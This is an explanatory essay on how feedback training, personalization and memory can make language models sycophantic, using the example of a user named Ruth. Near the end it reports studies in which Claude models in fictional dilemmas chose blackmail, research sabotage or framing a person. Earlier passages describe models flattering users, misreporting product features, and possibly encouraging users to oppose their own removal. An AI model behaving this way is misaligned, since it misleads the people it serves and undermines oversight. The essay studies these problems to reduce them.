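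These trials measured how people responded to the model, not whether it wrongly agreed with them, so they don't contradict the benchmarks. Llama 3.1 70B produced both results. Memory didn't affect its appeal in the four-week trial, but it was also one of the 14 models that wrongly agreed more often when given a matching profile.

A change in agreement of this size would also be hard to see in people's ratings. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated affirming advice 9% to 15% higher than disapproving advice. If memory made a model wrongly agree 7 percentage points more often, and every message contained a claim that needed correction, average ratings would rise by only about 1%. Most messages contain no such claim. If one in 20 does, memory would cause one extra wrong agreement in roughly 290 messages.

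That is rare enough for a trial to miss, but the extra agreements would come when a user was mistaken. For someone like Ruth, that may be when she is deciding whether to resign.

The choice of model explains some of the remaining disagreement, though newer models aren't always safer. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with real students' profiles, while GPT-5.2 often gave way on MIST's moral questions. The studies also used different kinds of memory, and none could test ChatGPT's or Claude's own. Jain and colleagues note that companies don't offer these features through the interfaces researchers use, so the size of the effect in the products people use is unknown.

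### Rewards that depend on the user

Training a model for one user can teach it what that person tends to choose, while memory can only draw on how the model already responds to a description of them. The simplest training method is to make the reward depend on the user as well as the answer, so that the same reply to the same question can score well for one user and badly for another.

Variational preference learning is one way to fit a reward model to one user. A small network uses a few of the user's past choices to estimate a hidden variable that summarizes their taste. The estimate is a range of likely values instead of a single one, so it can reflect uncertainty about a new user. The reward model then scores answers using that variable.

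Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, describe a version from Meta that uses plain text instead. A model reads a user's past conversations and writes a summary of her preferences, called a persona. For each of her requests, the model drafts 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and the worst. Training then makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely when that persona is in the input.

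A second version learns from what users write next. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, only 1.25% of user messages were praise, but in 26.5% the user tried again and told the model what to change. The researchers had a model rewrite the criticized answer using that feedback and trained it to prefer the rewrite. Both versions did better than the comparison methods at personalization and following instructions.

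The personas in the paper's analysis mostly concern style: how expert, long, formal and structured a user likes answers to be. Learning that Ruth prefers short answers is harmless. But the rewriting method treats a user's complaint as evidence of a fault in the answer. If Ruth replies that she wanted support, not a lecture about money, the rewrite may leave out the rent and become the preferred answer. Jin and colleagues discard rewrites that score worse than the original, but the scores come from a reward model that is given Ruth's persona, so they may also favor the rewrite.

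### One method in full

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of per-user training, because they consulted the people whose preferences they had used. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated answers from 21 language models. The researchers used these ratings to train Llama 3.1 8B with personalized direct preference optimization (P-DPO).

Direct preference optimization runs the exact solution to the RLHF objective backwards: at a given optimization pressure, β, the change in an answer's probability reveals what reward the model is acting on. For an answer A that a user preferred to B, the implied lead is:

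m = (1/β) × [ln(new P(A) / starting P(A)) − ln(new P(B) / starting P(B))]

The Bradley-Terry formula turns this lead into a prediction, the chance that the user prefers A.

Ordinary direct preference optimization adjusts the weights until these predictions fit everyone's choices. P-DPO makes each prediction twice, once for the particular user and once for a generic user, and minimizes:

loss = −average of [α × ln(prediction for this user) + (1 − α) × ln(prediction for a generic user)]

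The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the personal prediction counts. New users get the generic version because the system hasn't learned their tastes yet.

The system identifies each user with an embedding, a block of numbers that it places before the user's message. The embedding takes up as much room as ten tokens but doesn't correspond to any words. The system builds it by mixing components that all users share, in proportions it learns for each person. Those proportions would be the only numbers specific to Ruth.

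If Ruth preferred A in one comparison, and β is 1 and α is 0.5, the predictions for Ruth and the generic user both start at 50% and the loss starts at 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B when Ruth's embedding is present, but changes nothing for the generic user, the lead for Ruth becomes ln 4, or 1.39. The prediction for her rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.46. Training can reduce the loss further by making A more likely for everyone.

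Two years after the original ratings, 530 of the participants came back and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was the original Llama model, the second was trained on everyone's ratings together, and the third was trained with P-DPO. The fourth received a written description of the user in its prompt, similar to what a memory system would provide.

| | Chosen first after one answer | Odds of ranking first after a conversation, relative to the original | Rating out of 100, relative to the original |
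|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the individual | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 |

Training on people's ratings produced most of the improvement. Tailoring that training to the individual added only about 1.5 points out of 100, and the two trained models' final rankings didn't differ by a statistically significant amount. The models that used written descriptions did poorly, but they also gave shorter answers, and people preferred longer ones. When the researchers adjusted for length, much of the penalty disappeared, so the poor result doesn't show that memory is unhelpful.

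The gain might have been small because the system knew little about each person. The original participants each gave about 46 ratings across about five conversations. Ruth could give that many in a few weeks. With more data, her version might fit her much better, which could be good or bad.

The two trained models were also more sycophantic than the others, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to seek a relationship, by 0.6 points. People rated answers higher when they had more of either trait, even after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length. But specific, concrete content predicted ratings about twice as strongly as sycophancy did. The published comparison groups the two trained models together, so we can't tell from it whether personal training increases sycophancy more than pooled training does.

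The study also casts doubt on much of the research on per-user methods, which usually tests them on simulated users. GPT-4o, playing each participant, ranked the four models in about the right order overall. But when it read a participant's own conversations, it picked that person's favorite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Simulated users who held their own conversations also valued relationship-seeking less than real people did, so tests with them could underestimate how far personal training would push a model toward it.

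### Learning from the next message

P-DPO needs ratings, which most users rarely give. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show how a model could instead learn from whatever the user writes next. After the user replies, the system asks how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had seen that reply in advance. The difference becomes the training signal for that word:

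signal = ln(probability with the reply in view / original probability)

In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no answer about whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. When the complaint is included in the model's context, the extra words become less likely. This gives them a negative signal, so training discourages them. The method needs no rating, reward model or second answer for comparison.

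The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 logged conversations from WildChat. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the model also got slightly better at following exact instructions. A smaller model gained more on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at hard math and coding questions. The experiments on adapting to individuals used simulated users, and none of the main benchmarks measured sycophancy.

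The method would train the model on Ruth's complaints about unwelcome facts just as it does on her complaints about length. Suppose the model had a 40% chance of mentioning the rent, mentioned it, and Ruth replied that she felt judged. If the chance would have been 10% had the model seen her reply first, the training signal is ln(0.10/0.40), or −1.39, and the model becomes less likely to mention rent next time. A more capable model might interpret her reply differently and keep the fact but phrase it more gently. Because the result depends on the model's own interpretation, a sycophantic model could train itself to be more sycophantic.

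Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, training on their signal amounts to maximizing the reward of the user who is replying. That reward reflects what the user wants at that moment, and the model may already have influenced those wishes. A conversation that ends without a reply also provides no training signal. If Ruth read the warning about her rent, closed the app and called her sister, the system would have no reply to learn from.

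*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same general idea to personal agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's own device. The software updates the agent while it is in use, using the user's corrections, repeated requests and explicit feedback.

### What people can use in late 2026

In the best recent description of practice, Kirk and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that deployed systems typically personalize by putting information about the user into the prompt. They described methods that learn a separate representation of each user from her preferences as a parallel line of research.

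| Method | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Notes, profiles or past chats in the input | Standard in services with hundreds of millions of users |
| Frequent retraining of a shared model on users' interactions | In use at Cursor, for programming |
| Rewards that depend on a written persona | Meta research on logged conversations |
| An embedding trained for each user | An experiment with 530 returning participants |
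| Updating a model from one user's replies | Research, tested for personalization on simulated users |
| Updating a personal agent while it works | Published research software |

"Typically" allows for exceptions, and a company could train a small adapter for each user without announcing it. The technical obstacles don't look large, since an embedding like the one in PRISM-X takes up very little space. But if a written profile already changes answers and ordinary pooled training gives most of the improvement, companies may see little reason to pay for the additional improvement from per-user training.

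### What averaging used to do

Training for one user has an obvious attraction: if Ruth's feedback changed only her own version, she couldn't make her neighbor's worse.

But pooling also protects Ruth from the effects of her own preferences. Suppose half of a service's users prefer agreement with their mistakes 90% of the time, and the other half prefer correction 90% of the time. The starting model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time. When the company pools their choices, they split evenly, so the reward gap is zero and training leaves agreement at 20%. If the company instead trains a separate version for each group at pressure 1, the formula used earlier gives 69% agreement for the first group's model and 3% for the second's.

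Personal training gives people who want correction a better model and people who reward flattery a much worse one. A shared model could produce a similar split if its input let it tell the two groups apart, as the simulated one did. Personal training doesn't need that information to produce the split, but it relies on less evidence. If Ruth has given only a few dozen ratings, those from one bad week at work could make up a large part of the data the system has about her.

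Outsiders would also find it harder to notice a problem. If Ruth's version were the only one that flattered its user, people couldn't spot it by comparing screenshots, as they did with ChatGPT in April 2025, and Ruth would be the person least likely to object. A company could run the same few hundred test questions through each user's version and compare the answers with the shared model's, without reading anyone's chats. That should catch a version that agrees with everything, but it might miss one that had merely stopped mentioning money when Ruth talked about her job.

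Memory has an advantage here, because a person can read and correct a note that she has a year's savings, but not the proportions in an embedding. The participants in PRISM-X seem to have cared about this kind of control. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods based on their explicit choices at 74 out of 100, and that of methods that infer things about them without asking at 52.5. Learning from replies probably belongs with the second kind, since people write replies to continue a conversation, not to train a model.

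Personal training also doesn't automatically keep one user's influence away from others. P-DPO adjusts the shared weights and shared components along with the individual proportions, so Ruth's ratings would still slightly change the model her neighbor uses. To prevent that, a company would have to freeze the shared model and train only her part. It would also have to keep her conversations with that version out of later pooled training, because a model can pick up a habit from old chats even when nothing rewards it, as Meta found with emoji.

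## Whose feedback counts when one model serves everyone?

When a company trains a shared model on everyone's feedback, it is in effect holding an election, though few users know they are voting. Some people give feedback far more often than others, and the method used to combine the feedback can favor a different response from the one most users prefer.

### Who does the rating?

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 20 of whom are deeply attached to the model. Each attached user chooses between pairs of answers ten times a month, and everyone else does so once. The attached users are 2% of users, but they make 200 of the 1,180 monthly choices, or about 17%.

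That can be enough to reverse the result. Suppose 90% of attached users prefer an answer that agrees with their mistakes, compared with 45% of other users. Then 45.9% of all users prefer agreement, but 52.6% of the choices favor it. By the log-odds formula used earlier, the reward gap is −0.16 if each user counts once and +0.11 if each choice counts once, so training would reduce agreement in the first case and increase it in the second.

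No company has published how often its attached users rate answers. Meta found that hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, which suggests that attached users may rate more than others. Public complaints are also heavily skewed. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 137,154 posts from a large Reddit forum, found that in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30.5% of complaints about the new model involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI researchers had estimated that companionship and social-emotional issues made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. The two figures measure different things, and people who had just lost a companion had more reason to post. But a company that judged its users by their complaints would greatly overestimate how many were attached.

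A company could keep frequent raters from having more influence by giving each person's ratings the same total weight. To do that, it must know which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and a user's ID, which protects privacy, but it would have to assign any such weights before removing that link. Equal weights would also leave out people who never rate an answer.

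### How the majority's favorite can lose

Even if everyone votes equally often, the usual training method can lead to flattery when most people prefer candor. In another invented example, a model can give a candid, flattering or bland answer. From best to worst, 55% of users rank these candid, flattering, bland, and 45% rank them flattering, bland, candid. Everyone compares every pair.

| Answer | Preferred to candid | Preferred to flattering | Preferred to bland | Average success |
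|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| Flattering | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| Bland | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

A majority prefers the candid answer to each of the others. But the flattering answer has the highest average win rate, because everyone prefers it to the bland one.

A reward model would also put the flattering answer first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

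Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the example gives the flattering answer a reward about 0.53 higher than the candid one. The formula then predicts that 63% of users would prefer flattery to candor, when only 45% do. If the starting model gives each answer a third of the time, training at pressure 5 makes it flatter users about 93% of the time.

Including the bland answer changes the result, even though people never prefer it to flattery. If the company had compared only the candid and flattering answers, candor would have earned the higher reward. So the engineers who choose which answers people compare also influence which values are rewarded, even if they never change a rating.

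The Borda count has a reasonable defense, though. Forty-five percent of these users rank the candid answer last, while nobody ranks the flattering one last. If a group were choosing a restaurant, that would be a good reason to accept the compromise. It is a weaker reason here because the flattering answer leaves out the rent.

### Strong needs and strategic votes

The reward model makes this error because it doesn't know who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information "hidden context". In their example, a chatbot advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly improves the service for most students but badly hurts the few who need the grant.

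If mentioning the grant leaves each of 80 wealthier students one point worse off and each of 20 poorer students twenty points better off, the net gain is 320 points, but mentioning it still loses the vote 80 to 20. These numbers are invented, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the higher average benefit, because a choice doesn't show how much it matters to the person making it.

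This complicates the case for giving everyone equal weight. Attached users may care more about a model's personality than someone who uses it for spreadsheets, and their extra ratings could crudely reflect that. But the number of ratings measures how often people use the buttons, not how much they need the answer they chose. Ruth, who talks to the model every night, could repeatedly choose reassuring answers even though she has a much greater need to hear about her savings. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

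People can also exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the example with three answers, suppose everyone who likes candor pretends to prefer the bland answer to the flattering one. The flattering answer's average success falls to 0.45, and candor wins with 0.55, so these raters get a better result by lying than by answering honestly. Scattered users would struggle to coordinate this, but an organized group might manage it.

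Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers other rules. One is to choose the answer that beats every rival in a majority vote, which would select candor here. But sometimes no such answer exists, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Siththaranjan and colleagues explore whether changing how a reward model learns could implement other voting rules.

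They also propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that developers can see where people disagree. In one test, they trained reward models on a mixture of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. The standard model scored an unsafe answer above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. When they used a model that predicted ranges and ranked answers by the low end of each range, the rate fell to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

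That caution suits cases in which some raters have noticed a danger. Applied to the three answers above, it would probably favor flattery even more, since flattery is the only answer nobody ranks last. A voting rule treats objections to harmful answers the same as objections to unwelcome ones, so someone still has to decide which objections should count.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

Users can also influence a model through protest, without their votes being used to train a reward model. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Users began protesting within hours, and OpenAI reversed its decision in less than a week.

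| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
| August 8 | Sam Altman promises to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers |
| August 12 | GPT-4o returns for all paying users, and Altman promises "plenty of notice" before any future removal |
| September 27 | The head of ChatGPT confirms that sensitive or emotional chats may switch to another model, whichever one the user picked |
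| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o |
| February 13 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT but remains available to software developers |

Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake. He also wrote that some people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than earlier attachments to technology. But he told Platformer that the number of people with intense relationships with individual models was still small.

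The size of the protest is hard to judge. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, almost ten posts each on average, so the post count overstates how many people took part. A petition that began in April 2025 had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. About thirty people attended a vigil outside OpenAI's offices two weeks after the retirement.

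OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It didn't say how many users that was, but 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000 people. Campaigners replied that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all, and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back. Their objection is fair, because defaults can greatly reduce how often people use an alternative, but it doesn't show how many would have chosen GPT-4o if the two models had been equally easy to reach.

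The campaign failed to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but OpenAI said in its announcement that users' feedback "directly shaped" later models, including their personality and their help with creative ideas. So people who had asked to keep one model also helped change the models everyone else received. These mostly sound like changes of tone, but in the same announcement OpenAI promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses", which could also affect values, depending on which warnings disappear.

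### What the protesters wanted

The protesters' posts expressed more than loneliness or a wish to be flattered. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and some posts did both. One person had used it as a creative partner in a business and lost it without warning. Another had named a companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

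Wu's larger sample includes the months around the final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% praised its style or the quality of its answers. Another 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% said no other model could adequately replace it, with many posts giving two reasons. Among posts that made a demand, calls for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46%) were slightly more common than calls to restore or keep the model (42%). Wu used GPT-4o mini for the main classification and hasn't finished checking its reliability, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

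The protesters' argument about choice doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o was good for them. They had paid for a service that let them select a model, built habits around one, and then lost it in a decision they had no say in. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. In Lai's sample, posts that mentioned a loss of choice were almost twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights, but they weren't clearly more likely to express grief.

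This is a strong argument for notice, explanation and perhaps continued access, but a much weaker one for changing the shared model. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4o as an option, Ruth's neighbor could still have used something else, whereas making the next default model more like GPT-4o would change his answers too. Some campaigners asked for even less than keeping it as an option. They wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights so that others could run it, or at least promise not to delete them. Shortly before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that others were trying to build their own replacements.

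One reason to discount users' pleas to keep a model is that the model may have helped to produce them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The paper's title also disputes the common complaint that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy.

The risk is real, but a company relying on the warning alone could dismiss any loyal user, including those who depended on GPT-4o for their work. People also protest when they lose something that was good for them. The complaints extend beyond GPT-4o. In November 2026, Blake reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users were mourning that model and calling GPT-6.2 inferior.

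### Grief after an update

Companies can distress users by changing a model, whether or not the users' attachment to it was valuable. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. They also expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about.

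A later study by De Freitas's team compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, the arrival of GPT-5 and Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. Replika made its change after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

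The researchers studied the words in people's posts rather than clinical diagnoses, and people who post on Reddit aren't typical users. Some of the negative posts about GPT-5 were probably ordinary complaints about a new product. The results still give companies a reason to change models carefully, even when the change makes a model more honest. If a company suddenly replaced Ruth's model with a version trained not to flatter her, the new version might give her better advice, but she might no longer want to talk to it.

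It's less clear that grief should give people more say over the model's values. De Freitas says attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can bring real support, but that it leaves people exposed to harm from the company's decisions. That suggests the company has a duty to warn users and help them through a change. If distress also gave users more say, the company would have to listen most to the people its product had made most dependent.

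Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT had begun rising soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and that their monitoring method could have detected the rise by that October. Monitoring posts is safer than training on them, because a sudden increase can prompt researchers to investigate what is happening to people without teaching the model to produce whatever the posters liked.

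### Did people agree to this?

Ruth may have accepted the terms of service seven months ago, when she wanted help with a recipe. She has since told the model about her debts, her fears and her quarrels with her sister. She probably wouldn't see her original agreement as consent to use those conversations to train a model for strangers.

Ruth can opt out of training, but ChatGPT's training setting is on by default for personal accounts, and it applies equally to a conversation about a spreadsheet and one about a marriage. When she gives a thumbs-up, she may not realize that she is sharing the whole conversation as well as praising the last answer. She can't take her data back out of a trained model, so she needs to understand the choice before she makes it.

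People in Ruth's position may not be thinking about privacy. In Dai and colleagues' sample, 0.4% of posts about using ChatGPT for companionship mentioned privacy concerns, compared with 1.6% of all posts and 3.5% of posts about therapy or emotional support. The companionship figure may be low because people post about other things, but someone who thinks of the model as a confidant may also forget that a company keeps the transcript.

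California law does little about this. The state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise believe it is human, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and to give minors extra protection. It doesn't require separate permission to train on intimate conversations.

China's internet regulator proposed a stricter approach in December 2025, in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage people emotionally. Unless another law made an exception, providers would need consent separate from the general terms of service before training models on users' conversations or sensitive personal information. The draft would also bar providers from designing services to replace human contact or encourage dependence.

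Separate consent would give Ruth a clearer choice, but it wouldn't settle whether that choice should affect other people. Her sister never agreed to appear in the training data, and her neighbor never agreed to receive answers shaped by what comforts Ruth. A person can consent to the use of her own words, but not on behalf of everyone who will use the resulting model.

Consent rules also change whose feedback the model learns from. In the first example, attached users supplied 17% of the choices. If half of the other users opted out over privacy and none of the attached users did, that share would rise to 29%. A rule requiring separate consent for intimate conversations could have the opposite effect, because many attached users might refuse. The model would then learn how to treat people like Ruth mostly from people who have never relied on it in that way.

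## Can feedback be made to reward care?

A company could weight every user's feedback equally and still train its model to flatter, because people usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. Developers can try to correct those ratings afterwards by penalizing agreement or filtering out harmful conversations, and they can try to catch a bad model before launch with release tests like the ones OpenAI promised. They can also change what people rate, or replace people's approval with written values or another model's judgment.

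### Asking after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that an instant rating is partly a prediction of how things will turn out. When Ruth gives a thumbs-up to the "fresh start" answer, she is partly guessing that quitting will go well, and the answer has influenced her guess. A model can therefore earn a better rating by making her more hopeful, even if it doesn't improve her prospects.

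Suppose finding a new job before her money runs out would be worth 10 points to Ruth, running out of money would be worth −6, and staying in her current job would be worth zero. Her real chance of finding a job in time is 25%.

| The model's answer | Chance Ruth then believes she has | What she does | What she expects when she rates it | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 70% | Quits | +5.2 | −2 |
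| Frank | 25% | Stays | 0 | 0 |

Training on ratings she gave after living with the result, instead of on her instant ratings, would favor frankness over reassurance. But real consequences take months to arrive, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to collect better data. Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has a model simulate what the user does next and what happens to her before asking for a rating. The simulation has to be based on the facts rather than the chatbot's description of them, because an overly optimistic description would distort the rating again.

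They tried this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's stated need scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with a higher score the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. Another model played the customer and supplied the ratings.

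When the chatbot was trained on instant ratings, customers' satisfaction rose but their real scores fell below zero. In one example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the products were 8K, when none were. Satisfaction and real scores both rose when the chatbot was trained on hindsight ratings instead.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots built on Llama 3 8B. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their need, and they could return it. Finally, everyone rated the chatbot again.

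| | Chatbot trained on instant ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company comparing these chatbots by instant ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest one.

A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but to judge Ruth's case it would have to predict how long she would look for work and how she would feel about it. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator needn't be perfect, because the chatbot can't change the simulator's mistakes by what it tells the user. That removes the incentive to mislead the user, but training could still reward advice that the simulator wrongly predicts will go well. If the simulator overestimated how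 well people do after quitting their jobs, the chatbot would learn to recommend quitting.

Hindsight also helps only with harms that a person eventually notices. Claude users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations highly, and a simulated user might do the same. Hindsight training did substantially improve real scores in the restaurant and course versions as well as the shopping one, and a model trained only on shopping became more truthful on general tests. Its sycophancy changed less. On a benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on instant ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight ratings 0.667.

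### Why return visits aren't hindsight

Return visits are a poor substitute for hindsight ratings, even though both come after the advice. A hindsight rating concerns a particular answer and what came of it, but a user may return for reasons unrelated to either. Bad advice could even make someone return more often. If Ruth quit and ran out of money, she would probably talk to the model more than ever, because she would have more free time and more to worry about, and she might be too embarrassed to tell her sister.

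A company could instead ask her three months later about the answer itself, showing her what she had told the model that evening. This would miss people who had left the service, and the company would have to keep a sensitive conversation and bring it up again. But even a few willing participants would let the company check the simulator's predictions against what happened to them.

### Rewarding agreement only when the user is right

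A company can also change which judgments it trains on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest sorting preference data by whether the user's claim is valid, what it is about and how open she seems to disagreement. The company would then weight each group so that training doesn't reward agreement where the user needs correction. The researchers haven't trained a model on data weighted this way.

Feedback can teach a model to agree with mistaken users even when raters behave sensibly. Suppose that 80% of users' claims in a dataset are valid, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer 90% of the time when the claim is valid and 30% of the time when it is mistaken. Overall, they prefer agreement 78% of the time. A reward model that can detect agreement but not mistakes would learn a reward gap of about 1.27 in favor of agreement, even when the user is mistaken.

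If the company weights the data so that half the claims are mistaken, the gap falls to about 0.41. It reaches zero when two-thirds are mistaken, but then the reward model no longer favors agreement with people who are right. Balancing works properly only if the reward model can learn to tell valid claims from mistaken ones. The extra weight on mistaken claims strengthens the training incentive to learn this, but doesn't supply the necessary knowledge.

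Balancing can also backfire. Visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favored agreeable answers to invalid moral claims, so giving those examples more weight would teach a model to flatter more. A company would have to give those examples less weight or ask other people to judge them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and cite Community Alignment, whose raters showed little overall preference for agreement.

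Like the agreement penalty, balancing works only on claims that someone can check. If Ruth asks whether to quit, she hasn't made a claim to label, and the answer that doesn't mention her rent could end up in the data as harmless encouragement.

### Writing the values down

Companies can also write down what they want from a model and train it toward that, so that approval no longer sets the standard. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic tells the model not to be sycophantic or encourage reliance on itself that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. This is close to Plutarch's test of how a friend treats one's other friends.

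The constitution also rules out white lies and deliberately misleading people through selective framing. That would cover a model that left out Ruth's rent to please her, whereas a penalty on false statements would not. Anthropic's summary generally puts being ethical, which includes being honest, ahead of being helpful when the two conflict. Users still have a good deal of choice. For example, they can ask for harsh feedback, or ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as they show no signs of risk.

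OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, under which models should help users without flattering them or always agreeing. OpenAI later added guidance to discourage emotional reliance on the model and support people's ties to others. But most of the Spec consists of defaults that users and developers can override within OpenAI's limits. The Decoder reported that Joanne Jang, who worked on model behavior at OpenAI, said no single set of standards would please everyone.

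The two companies differ in how much they want the model to act on its own idea of what is good. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own. OpenAI says benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command consisting of the Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users. It defends this as respect for human autonomy. Under OpenAI's approach, Ruth's protection depends more on which rules she or a developer can switch off.

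Neither document changes a model until someone trains on it. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the flattering update of April 2025.

### Does the training carry over?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic turns its constitution into training data and which kinds of data work. They tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

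Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the answers in those scenarios also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. A very different dataset, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much data as that larger set. It also improved behavior more on a broader set of automated tests.

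To make the advice data, Claude wrote a reply to each user and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the team skipped the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

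Blackmail is very different from flattery, but there is separate evidence on sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the problems they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained on, to longer conversations and to larger models. But researchers already know how to measure these problems, whereas no standard benchmark measures whether a model still remembers a user's rent after seven months of friendly conversation.

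Lindsey, who studies models' internal processes at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that did better, but they also found that the most obvious training, on examples resembling the test, could improve the test score without improving behavior elsewhere.

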